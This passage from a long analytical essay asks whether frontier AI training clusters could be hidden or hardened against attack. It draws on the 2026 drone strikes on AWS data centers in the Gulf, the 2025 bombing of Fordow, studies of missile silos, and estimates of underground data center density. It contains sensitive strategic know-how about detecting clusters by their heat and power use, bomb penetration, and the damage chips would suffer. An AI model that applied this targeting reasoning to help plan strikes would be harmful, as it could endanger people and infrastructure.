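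A single campus is less necessary than Webster suggests. Distance makes training harder, but Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 on chips in more than one data center. Even if a government insisted on a single campus, this argument would not be a reason to put it in Beijing.

The lake could help cool a large cluster but would not hide much of its heat. If 100,000 H100s released their heat, about 150 megawatts, into a lake of 1 square kilometer, each square meter of the surface would have to shed an extra 150 watts. A lake loses very roughly 30 to 40 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, so the surface would warm by about 4 or 5 degrees. Thermal satellites could detect this warming in repeated images, and in a Beijing winter the water might stay open while other lakes froze. A 1-gigawatt campus would release far more heat than a lake of that size could absorb without an obvious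 change.

The site would also draw attention to the computers. Foreign intelligence agencies watch a new wartime headquarters closely, and it could be one of the first targets in a major war. An ordinary industrial park might be a better place to keep an AI project secret. On the other hand, placing the computers beside a leadership bunker could deter a limited strike, because Chinese leaders might interpret the strike as an attempt to kill them. In a MAIM standoff, the attacker's fear of escalation might protect the cluster more than its rock cover would.

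### How tunnels misled analysts before

In December 2009, a Chinese military newspaper described a tunnel network that the country's missile forces were building in the mountains of Hebei. The network reportedly stretched for more than 5,000 kilometers (3,107 miles), according to *China's "Underground Great Wall" and Nuclear Deterrence* (Hsiao, 2009).

Two years later a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber published a study of the tunnels. Western media then reported that the tunnels might contain 3,000 nuclear warheads, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underground Great Wall of China*. Most estimates of China's arsenal at the time were in the low hundreds. One argument for the larger number was that nobody would dig thousands of kilometers of tunnel for so few weapons.

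Acton disagreed in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Chinese leaders feared that the United States wanted the ability to destroy their whole nuclear force, and Washington had refused to rule this out. He thought the fear was exaggerated but probably genuine, and it gave China a reason to build a very long tunnel network for a small arsenal. A small force may need more tunnel per missile, since moving a few missiles among many possible hiding places makes them harder to find.

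Later estimates support Acton. The tunnels were real, but their length was a poor guide to what they held. The Pentagon put China's arsenal at a little over 600 warheads in 2024, after several years of rapid growth, and Straight Arrow News cites its forecast of 1,500 by 2035. Even that forecast is half the number the media attributed to the tunnels in 2011.

### Evidence that could test the AI hypothesis

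Much of what observers have reported at Beijing Military City would be there with or without a data center. An observation is useful evidence of a large training cluster only if it is more likely when the complex contains one than when it is only a headquarters and bunker. The table uses a cluster of 100,000 H100s as an example.

| Type of evidence | Headquarters and bunker only | With a large training cluster |
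|---|---|---|
| Guards, closed roads, photography bans | Expected | Expected |
| Underground rooms and communications cables | Expected | Expected |
| Electricity supply | Probably tens of megawatts at most | At least 150 MW more, plus cooling |
| Heat rejection | Enough for offices and communications rooms | Large banks of chillers or cooling towers, or a warmed lake |
| Equipment deliveries | Office, military and communications equipment | About 12,500 GPU servers, with racks and network switches |
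| Staff | Military and support personnel | Also many data center technicians |

More evidence of the kinds in the first two rows would not help Webster's case. A new high-voltage connection far larger than a headquarters needs, with cooling equipment to match, would be stronger evidence. Procurement notices, job advertisements or testimony from builders could add to it. Chip records might also help, because analysts might notice if so many chips left suppliers without appearing at any known data center.

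A finished complex with a modest power supply and ordinary cooling equipment would be evidence against the hypothesis, though it could still hold a small cluster. A modern headquarters could easily have as much AI hardware as the Lianghekou tunnel, for intelligence analysis or planning. Such a system might matter a great deal to the armed forces, but it would not be the enormous AGI project that Webster has in mind.

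Webster is right that a covert program would try to hide its traces, but the absence of traces still cannot support his hypothesis, because it is at least as likely without a data center as with one. Observers will almost certainly find no sign of a data center if the complex has none, but a mistake might reveal a real one.

If an analyst initially gives the hypothesis a 2 percent chance and thinks a search would miss a hidden cluster half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If the analyst assumes perfect concealment, the chance stays at 2 percent. Finding nothing cannot raise the chance, however good the analyst assumes the concealment to be.

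The searches so far also provide little evidence against the hypothesis. In January 2025 the site was at an early stage of construction, and builders usually install large transformers and cooling equipment after they finish the excavation and the main structure. Images of the completed complex, especially thermal images taken in winter, would be a much better test.

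## The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Nobody has bombed a Chinese data center, so the best evidence of how an attack affects an exposed one comes from the Persian Gulf. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities, part of Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

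### March 1 and 2

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on February 28. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The first days are unusually well documented because AWS posted updates on its public status page every few hours.

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are far enough apart that a fire or flood should not affect two of them, but close enough to exchange data quickly. A customer with copies in two zones can keep operating if one fails. The UAE region has three zones.

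AWS reported that at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck a data center in one UAE zone, "creating sparks and fire". Customers who used several zones were unaffected, and for about 17 hours the backup arrangements mostly worked. On the morning of March 2, a second UAE zone lost power within minutes of a zone in Bahrain. Some accounts date all three failures to March 1, possibly because AWS's notices use US Pacific time, in which it was still that evening.

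AWS first mentioned drones a day and a half after the first hit. It confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE facilities and that one had landed near a Bahrain facility and damaged it.

Losing the second UAE zone caused far more disruption than losing the first. AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the loss of one zone, but with two down, customers often could not store or retrieve files. Machines already running in the third zone kept working, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region.

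### Power, fire, water and structural damage

At the first UAE site, the fire department shut off both grid power and the backup generators while it fought the fire. AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. A power cut alone does little harm to computers, and AWS initially expected recovery to take hours.

Fire and water can ruin equipment that the explosion missed. AWS reported that firefighting had caused water damage at some sites, though it did not say which. It also reported structural damage, which can delay a restart even if the servers survive, because they need a safe building with working cooling. By March 2 AWS had warned that it had to repair "facilities, cooling and power systems" before it could restore service.

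AWS does not appear to have published the number of servers it lost, the repair bill or a breakdown of the damage at each site. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the explosions and how much from the fires and water. A drone can put a data center out of action without hitting it, as happened at the Bahrain facility.

### Recovery and later attacks

AWS restored some services through software changes before it could repair the buildings. By March 3 it had changed S3 so that customers in the UAE could save new files and retrieve them, but full access to older files still depended on the damaged sites. AWS also urged customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia.

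AWS's repair estimates kept getting longer. On March 1 it expected repairs at the first site to take several hours, and the next day it expected repairs to take at least a day. On April 30 it expected repairs in both regions to take several months. On September 15 it announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had run normally in early March. Its status page still listed both regions as disrupted in mid-November.

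Bahrain's losses were greater partly because the attacks continued. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed another disruption there after drone attacks in late March. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran struck an AWS facility there on April 1 and that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire. AWS later said that the disruption of a second zone in April had made its whole Bahrain region unavailable, but did not link that disruption to a particular strike.

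Pingoru's monitoring page, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), marks the Bahrain outage as resolved on April 21, but AWS's own log contradicts this. After the April 30 notice, MongoDB, which runs customers' databases on AWS, told them in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain.

In July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of the Bahrain data center with missiles. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's status page, but the page was a poor test because the region had been offline since April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports the missile strike as fact, but the claim that the site was destroyed comes from Iranian statements.

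These later attacks make it hard to blame Bahrain's permanent losses on the first drone. The first UAE zone is a better example of what one strike can do, since there are no confirmed reports of a second hit there, but AWS has not explained why it could not recover that zone's data.

### Iran's stated reasons

The IRGC said it was attacking data centers that supported the enemy's military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR. Iran's Fars news agency gave a similar reason for the first Bahrain strike. In July the IRGC instead described its attack as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran.

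The claim of military use is hard to check because a cloud data center serves many customers and AWS does not publish which customers use which building. Even confirming that a military was a customer would not settle whether the strikes were lawful, for the same reasons that apply to China's supercomputing centers.

Iran also may not have meant to hit all three sites in March. In Bahrain, it could have aimed the drone at the data center and narrowly missed, or aimed at something else and then claimed the damage. Iran also sent so many drones at the UAE, which had intercepted more than 2,200 by May 10, that some drones or debris probably fell on buildings Iran had not targeted. But two direct hits on one company's sites within a day seem unlikely to be an accident.

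The evidence of intent is stronger for the later attacks. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the April 1 strike came a day after the IRGC threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple and other American companies. Capacity reports that the IRGC named 18 companies it accused of helping to plan American strikes. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had counted 29 technology facilities on Iran's target list in March.

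### Lost cloud service and lost training capacity

In a cloud outage, the amount of service customers lose can be very different from the amount of computing equipment the operator loses. In the UAE, the outage on March 2 was worse than the physical damage would suggest, because customers could not start new machines even in the undamaged zone. In Bahrain, most customers had moved elsewhere before the region failed, so they lost less service than the state of the buildings implied.

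A bank that rents a few dozen servers can restart on another continent if it has a backup, but a developer who loses a training cluster needs another of similar size with the chips already linked together. Few companies keep one idle. Even ordinary cloud capacity was tight after the first UAE strike. AWS warned that demand in the remaining zones was causing delays and that customers might have to accept different types of machine.

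On the other hand, a training run can tolerate a short interruption better than a bank can. It has no customers waiting for a reply, and if the chips and a recent checkpoint survive, a two-day power cut delays the run by about two days.

Lost training capacity is better measured in chip-days (one chip running for one day). The table shows the chip-days lost in three hypothetical attacks on a cluster of 100,000 chips. The repair times are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

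| Damage | Chip-days lost | Equivalent stoppage of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No power for 10 days, no chips damaged | 1 million | 10 days |
| No power for 10 days, and 10,000 chips destroyed and replaced after 180 days | 2.7 million | 27 days |
| All chips destroyed and replaced after a year | 36.5 million | 365 days |

A public status page could look the same in all three cases for the first ten days. The permanent data loss in the Gulf is also a poor guide, because it concerns lost files rather than lost chips.

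AWS's list of disrupted services in both regions includes Bedrock and SageMaker, its tools for running and building AI models. No large training cluster appears in the list or the notices, so the strikes provide no direct measurement of lost training capacity. They are still good evidence that drones can put data centers out of service for months.

### From the Gulf to inland China

The UAE and Bahrain are across the Gulf from Iran, well within range of its drones. Ulanqab and Guizhou are hundreds of kilometers from the sea, and a drone launched from outside China would have to cross heavily defended airspace to reach them. The UAE also has strong air defenses, but Iran could launch thousands of drones from its own territory. An attacker would struggle to do the same against inland China.

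Cheap weapons can sometimes reach distant targets. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, with small drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. But that operation took about a year and a half to prepare and depended on people inside Russia. A similar attack on one Chinese data center might be possible, but repeating it against many sites over several months, as Iran did on a smaller scale in Bahrain, would be much harder.

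The political risks are also very different. Iran was already at war when it attacked American-owned buildings in small neighboring states without nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on a data center in Guizhou would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

### Protection after the strikes

AWS did not identify the drones that hit its sites. By most estimates, Iran's common Shahed-type attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large data center. Their warheads weigh roughly 50 kilograms, so netting, thicker walls and stronger roofs could stop some of them or limit the damage. Better barriers between rooms could keep a fire from spreading. These measures would not reliably stop a cruise missile with a warhead several times heavier, let alone a penetrating bomb, but they would reduce the options of an attacker without such weapons.

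In Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost said that missile attacks had "not been the top priority" for ordinary data centers. Operators worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives, so they installed fences, vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and strong doors. Most of these defenses protect a building from attackers on the ground but not from a drone that hits the roof.

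Integrated Security Systems estimates that extra protection such as perimeter walls or shielding for servers could add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has a reason to make hardening sound affordable. It is unclear whether the percentage applies to the building alone or includes the chips. Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* values OpenAI's planned Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion, and 5 to 7 percent of that total would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion.

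Iran has threatened the Stargate site with "total and complete destruction", and Ynetnews reports that the UAE is preparing air defenses around it. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, suggested missile defense for data centers in the region, according to Fortune. Air defense could stop heavier weapons than netting can, but interceptors are often expensive, and cities and air bases may need the same batteries.

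Operators can also prepare to lose a whole region. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026), a paper on keeping cloud systems under control during a crisis, notes that many backup plans cover the failure of a single zone but not a regional conflict. It adds that someone needs the authority to move data across borders in an emergency, even if privacy or security rules might normally forbid it. Copies abroad would have saved the data that AWS customers lost, and would have cost far less than a bombproof building.

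The strikes have not ended the Gulf's data center plans. They had affected only a handful of the region's 233 data centers, according to an early count by the research firm DC Byte, cited in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*. The Middle East Institute argues that Iran failed to scare investors away from the 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are planning. However, Tom's Hardware reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease in Abu Dhabi, more than a year after announcing the project. The delay may have other causes, but it suggests that the plans are still uncertain.

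UAE officials have also hinted at building data centers underground. Semafor found few companies doing so and put the cost in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot. A drone like those that hit AWS could not get through tens of meters of rock to a computer hall, but it could damage power and cooling equipment outside.

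## The 2025 strike on Fordow

Rock that stops a drone might not stop a large penetrating bomb. The best public evidence comes from Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain about 60 miles south of Tehran. In June 2025 the United States attacked the plant with its heaviest penetrating bombs.

### Fourteen bombs and more than 125 aircraft

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and air defenses on June 13. The United States joined on June 22, Iranian time, with Operation Midnight Hammer. It attacked the enrichment plant at Fordow, the larger one at Natanz, and Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium and stored enriched material in tunnels.

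Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew 18 hours from the United States and dropped 14 GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, according to Olay's Pentagon news report, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*. Each bomb weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes), and this was the weapon's first use in combat. A submarine also fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan, bringing the total to about 75 guided weapons. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 125 aircraft took part, including decoys, according to OPB's *Pentagon says Iranian nuclear capabilities are 'devastated' after U.S. strikes* (2025).

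*'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025) says that 12 of the 14 bombs fell on Fordow. The U.S. Air Force's version of the article, *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site*, says that all 14 fell on Fordow and a second facility. The two accounts agree if the other two bombs hit Natanz. A B-2 carries two GBU-57s, so Fordow alone required six of the fleet's 19 bombers.

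Preparation for the strike dates to 2009, when an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies underground targets for the Pentagon, began examining what looked like a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. He and a colleague spent 15 years studying the site. They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could reach it, and worked with industry to develop the GBU-57, which was tested in hundreds of shots.

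Caine said the operation itself had gone from planning to execution in "a matter of weeks". That was possible because the bomb, the bombers and the study of the plant already existed. A government that found a new deep site would start with the same bomb but without years of knowledge about the mountain.

### A 60-meter bomb and a 90-meter mountain

The GBU-57 can penetrate at least 60 meters, according to Asia Times. Ynet puts Fordow at about 90 meters underground, and other published estimates start at around 80. On these figures, a single bomb would stop 20 to 30 meters short of the plant.

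That subtraction is not very reliable, because penetration depends on the ground as much as on the bomb. A bomb enters the rock with a fixed amount of energy and uses it up breaking and pushing aside material, so it travels farther through soil or weak rock than through granite. According to one widely repeated set of figures, the GBU-57 penetrates about 60 meters of ordinary reinforced concrete but only 8 meters of concrete twice as strong. Such a steep drop is suspicious, and the Air Force has not published the test results needed to check it.

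The rock in a mountain is also rarely uniform. Cracks, softer beds and water can change how deep a bomb penetrates, and a boundary between hard and soft layers can deflect it. Two rooms at the same depth in different mountains could therefore have quite different protection.

Several bombs can go deeper than one if they land close together, because each breaks up rock in the path of the next. But the gain from each bomb is hard to predict, because rubble falls back into the hole and a later bomb may land slightly to one side or enter at a different angle. Multiplying one bomb's 60 meters by 12 therefore doesn't give the depth that 12 bombs would reach.

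A bomb can damage the contents of a room without reaching it. An underground explosion sends a shock through the rock, which can shake equipment or bring down part of a ceiling some distance away. How far a damaging shock travels depends on the rock and on how fragile the equipment is.

Caine said all the bombs reached their intended targets and functioned as designed. This is good evidence that the weapon worked at Fordow, but it doesn't establish how much rock the weapon can penetrate in general. The planners had studied how the plant was built, so the bombs may not have had to go through the full thickness of undisturbed rock.

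The United States treated Isfahan, one of the three sites, differently. CNN reported a few days after the attack that Caine had told senators the tunnels there were so deep that the GBU-57, the largest American conventional bomb, would probably not be effective.

### The first damage assessments

Within days, officials were giving very different accounts of what the attack had achieved.

| Who | Date in 2025 | Assessment |
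|---|---|---|
| General Caine | June 22 | "Extremely severe damage and destruction" at all three sites |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | June 24 | Program set back by months, not destroyed |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | June 25 | Key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 25 | Fordow inoperable and the weapons effort set back many years |
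| Iran's foreign ministry | June 25 | Nuclear installations badly damaged |
| Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei | June 26 | The United States achieved nothing significant |
| Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | July 2 | Program set back by one to two years |

The leaked assessment was preliminary and low-confidence, Fox News (2025) noted. Analysts had produced it within days, before they could have collected much evidence. The more confident official claims also deserve some caution. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was defending an operation that President Trump had already called a complete success, and Caine told reporters that the intelligence agencies, rather than his own staff, were responsible for assessing damage.

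Iran's foreign ministry had more reason to minimize the damage than to exaggerate it, so its admission is fairly strong evidence that the damage was serious. Khamenei's statement is less informative, because he would probably have claimed a victory whatever had happened.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, had the most detailed knowledge of the plant from its inspections, but it could not get in after the attack. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, inferred the damage from the craters, which showed that the United States had used ground-penetrating bombs, and from centrifuges' extreme sensitivity to vibration. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, he told member states on June 23 that he expected "very significant damage". Three days later he said that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer running. But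 he thought "annihilated" was too strong a word for the damage to Iran's program, according to The Hill's *UN watchdog* (2025).

Much of the disagreement was about whether to measure the damage to the plants or the delay to the program. Bombs can wreck a plant but delay the program by only a few months if the country has machines and material elsewhere. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that Iran would have to rebuild all three facilities entirely, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025). That could be true even if Iran didn't need those facilities to continue its program.

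By September 2025 the evidence for severe damage was stronger. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, used IAEA reports to estimate that the June attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, though inspectors had not counted the broken machines. The institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the three bombed sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

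### What had changed by late 2026

Fordow has probably stayed closed. In February 2026 the IAEA saw activity there and at Natanz in satellite images but could not tell what it was, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Images from July showed repairs at other sites but no restoration work at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. The images are evidence against a large reconstruction project, but they do not prove that every machine is broken, because satellites cannot see into the halls.

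The threat of further attacks may also help explain the closure. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, one of the first confirmed strikes on a nuclear site damaged vehicle entrances to the underground plant at Natanz, according to the Associated Press' *Satellite images show damage to Iran's Natanz nuclear facility* (2026). Iranian leaders would have had little reason to repair Fordow at great expense if they expected American bombers to return.

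The nuclear program as a whole has survived. The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the roughly 90 percent that weapons usually need. With more enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Nobody outside Iran has verified the material's location or condition. Grossi said in March that he thought a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels.

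Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before Israel's first attack. In November 2026, the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By then, Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for nearly 17 months.

The uranium was valuable enough that the United States and Iran were still bargaining over it a year after the bombing. According to an unofficial text of the IAEA's November report, posted on the Iranian news site Tabnak, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum in June 2026 that included a plan to dilute the stockpile under the agency's supervision, but three weeks later Trump declared the memorandum over.

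Iran has kept working on Pickaxe Mountain, a granite site near Natanz that is an even more difficult target than Fordow. Satellite images show more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) by the American think tank CSIS. CSIS thinks the GBU-57 could have difficulty destroying the site completely. According to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), CSIS saw no sign of uranium enrichment there and could not confirm an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges to the site.

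The attack on Fordow very probably caused severe damage and may have closed the plant for good, but it did not end Iran's nuclear program. The attack probably also encouraged Iran to dig deeper, although work at Pickaxe Mountain had started years before.

### Centrifuges and AI chips

Grossi could be fairly confident about the damage at Fordow without going inside because centrifuges are fragile. A centrifuge's rotor is a thin tube that turns tens of thousands of times a minute, and a strong jolt can make it hit its casing and break apart. AI chips have no moving parts, and server makers design their machines to survive transport by truck. Many also rate them for shocks of several times the force of gravity while running.

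Some parts of a cluster are more fragile than its chips. A rack that weighs more than a tonne can tip over, a cooling pipe can leak onto electronics, and a shaken optical connector can stop working. A falling ceiling would crush both servers and centrifuges. But a shock strong enough to destroy nearly every centrifuge in an enrichment hall might leave most of the chips in a data center usable, and technicians could test them and move the working ones elsewhere. No published experiment has exposed a modern AI cluster to this kind of attack, so the size of the difference in damage is unknown.

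An outsider would find it correspondingly harder to judge the damage. If a buried data center stopped releasing heat, an attacker could tell that it had stopped computing but not how many chips had survived.

A power cut can also do more lasting damage to an enrichment plant than to a data center. On June 13, 2025 Israel destroyed the substation, main power building and backup generators at Natanz, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025). Grossi told the BBC that the sudden loss of power had very probably destroyed or severely damaged the 15,000 centrifuges there, JNS (2025) reported. The IAEA later found signs that weapons had also hit the underground halls directly, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the power cut. A training cluster that lost power would stop, but its operators could resume training from a checkpoint once power returned.

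But a cluster depends much more heavily on outside supplies than an enrichment plant does. Even at a generous 200 watts each, the 22,000 centrifuges that the June attacks knocked out would have drawn less than 5 megawatts in total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts and has to release nearly all of it as heat. Iran could hide most of an enrichment plant's support equipment inside a mountain, but this would be much harder to do for a large cluster.

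Operators could move the equipment with enough warning. The 12,500 servers in such a cluster weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes, or about 80 truckloads by weight, not counting racks, switches and cooling equipment. Finding another building with 150 megawatts of spare power and cooling would be harder. Centrifuges need much less power, but installers must fit them back into a precise system of pipes, rebalance them and recalibrate them.

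Enriched uranium and trained AI models are both easier to move than the machines that produce them. On June 13 Iran's foreign minister told Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and a few hundred kilograms of uranium would fit in a truck. A trained model is even more portable because, unlike uranium, it can be copied. Its owner can store a copy in another province in advance and lose nothing if bombs destroy the original. Bombing a cluster after training has finished may therefore achieve little beyond preventing the next model.

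Replacement times are harder to compare. Iran made its own centrifuges, and in June 2025 Israel hit two workshops that produced parts for them. Later that month, Grossi said that Iran could nevertheless have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. Advanced chips come from a few very complex factories, and US export controls restrict what China can buy. But if China's reported totals use the same arithmetic, it added about 100 exaflops a month in the first half of 2026, so replacing the chips in a 100,000-H100 cluster would take roughly one month's growth. Power and cooling equipment could take longer to replace.

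The comparison with Fordow is therefore useful for judging what bombs can do to rock, but it probably overstates how many chips an underground shock would destroy. It also understates how easily an attacker could interrupt a large cluster from outside.

### Missile silos and deep rooms

In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024), Ryan Snyder, a physicist then at Princeton University, modeled whether accurate American cruise missiles with ordinary explosives could destroy the missiles inside Russian, Chinese and American silos. A missile silo is a vertical concrete tube with an armored door at ground level.

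Snyder started from what engineers have disclosed about nuclear attacks. The ground motion from a nearby nuclear explosion can throw a missile against the inside of its silo and wreck it while the concrete remains intact. Shock absorbers such as springs reduce the motion, but governments keep their designs secret. Snyder couldn't calculate how much shaking a missile can survive, so he estimated the motion that a nuclear explosion would cause at the limit of a silo's strength. He then worked out how close a conventional underground explosion would have to be to have a similar effect.

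Snyder calculated that one Tomahawk would have a 99.8 percent chance of destroying the missile inside a Chinese or Russian silo. The smaller JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, would have a 92 percent chance. These results assume that half the weapons land within 3 meters of the aim point. With pessimistic values for accuracy and several other factors, the chances fell to 80 percent for the Tomahawk and 59 percent for the JASSM.

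These probabilities assume that the weapon reaches the silo area, so they don't include the chance that Chinese defenses shoot it down. The strength of China's silos is also uncertain. Snyder based his estimate largely on Soviet-era Russian silos, because he saw little reason to think that China had built anything stronger. A later study, *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* (Sanchez, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. It found that they could destroy missiles in silos about as effectively as nuclear-armed ballistic missiles can, if they are as accurate as their designers intend.

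This does not mean that a cruise missile could destroy a data center at Fordow's depth. A silo is deep but has no rock above it, because its missile has to leave through the top, so an attacker only needs to reach the ground beside it. The shock from a cruise missile's warhead would be very weak after passing through the 90 meters of rock above the data center.

Asia Times blurs this difference when it compares the GBU-57's penetration depth of 60 meters with an estimated minimum depth of 25 meters for Chinese silos. The 25 meters is roughly the length of the hole, not the thickness of rock above the missile. The GBU-57 could very likely destroy a silo, but Snyder's results suggest much smaller weapons would be enough.

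A reinforced basement resembles a silo more than it does Fordow, since its equipment sits near the surface. Strong walls might keep the room standing, but shaking could still damage the equipment inside. Chips probably withstand shaking better than a missile full of propellant, so Snyder's percentages do not apply to them directly.

### Why China would be a harder target

The bombers that attacked Fordow met almost no resistance. Caine said that Iran's fighters did not take off and that its surface-to-air missiles apparently never detected the bombers. Stealth and decoys helped, but Israel had also spent nine days destroying Iranian air defenses. China has hundreds of modern fighters and one of the world's largest forces of long-range air-defense missiles, and a surprise strike on a data center there would face them before anyone had weakened them.

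Western Sichuan is also harder to reach than Fordow. It is about 1,000 kilometers from the nearest sea, while Fordow is roughly 500 kilometers from the Persian Gulf. The B-2s that struck Fordow flew more than 13,000 miles (21,000 kilometers) on a 36-hour round trip and refueled in the air. Tanker aircraft are large and not stealthy, so on a mission to China they would have to stay far from the coast, and the bombers would have to fly the rest of the way without refueling.

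If an attacker needed 12 GBU-57s for each deep site, ten sites would take 120 bombs, or 60 B-2 loads, which is over three times what the whole fleet can carry at once. China has far fewer than ten large underground clusters today. But it had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips each at the end of 2025, so even a campaign against surface campuses would be far larger than Midnight Hammer if it aimed to disable most of them.

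The greatest difference is that China could retaliate with far more force than Iran did. Iran answered Midnight Hammer by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar that most of the troops had already left, and a ceasefire followed. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, as well as missiles that can reach the United States.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and a conventional strike on a data center would not formally change that. However, Asia Times argues that the threat Snyder describes could push China toward launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the weapons land. Leaders would have only minutes to decide what the attacker was aiming at.

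Geography could make that judgment harder. Inner Mongolia contains one of China's large new missile fields as well as Huawei's Horinger campus and the data centers of Ulanqab. Cruise missiles flying toward the region could be heading for the missile field or the data centers. B-2s would be just as ambiguous, because they can carry nuclear bombs.

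## Could a large training cluster be put inside rock?

Iran could fit most of Fordow inside a mountain partly because centrifuges need little power. But in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety write that frontier AI data centers are "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground" to escape conventional attack. They give no figures for size or heat, but both claims can be checked with rough arithmetic.

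### How much computing fits in a tunnel

Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou have more than 30,000 square meters of space. If half of a site that size were machine room and each rack took up 3 square meters, including its share of the aisles, the site would hold 5,000 racks. They would draw 40 megawatts at 8 kilowatts each, which is typical of racks of ordinary servers, or 500 megawatts at 100 kilowatts each.

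The 100-kilowatt figure is realistic for current AI hardware, including China's. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* describes a cabinet that holds 64 AI chips, draws about 100 kilowatts, weighs 1.7 tonnes and takes up only 0.84 square meters of floor.

The assumption of 3 square meters per rack is too optimistic. In a keynote speech for Huawei, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said that a full system of 8,192 chips would fill 160 cabinets and occupy 1,000 square meters, or a little over 6 square meters per cabinet. Of those cabinets, 32 hold communications equipment rather than AI chips. The next version, planned for late 2027, needs 10 square meters per cabinet. Huawei's product page lists systems of only up to 1,024 chips, so the layout of the full-size version is less certain.

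Huawei's figures give almost the same power per square meter as a design for Lefdal, the former mine in Norway. *The Norwegian Solution* (Andersson, 2026), by Lefdal's chief commercial officer, describes a design with 10.5 megawatts of computers on one floor. *Data mining* (DCD, 2025), an account of a visit to the mine, says a floor can be up to 800 square meters. At that size, the design would have about 13 kilowatts per square meter.

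Intacture, which opened in an Italian dolomite mine in 2026, is much less dense. It has 6 megawatts of capacity and two tunnels, each apparently 170 meters long and 12 meters wide, according to *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026) from Gpi, one of the site's owners.

| Basis | Power per square meter | Power in 15,000 square meters |
|---|---|---|
| Intacture, whole tunnel floor | 1.5 kW | 22 MW |
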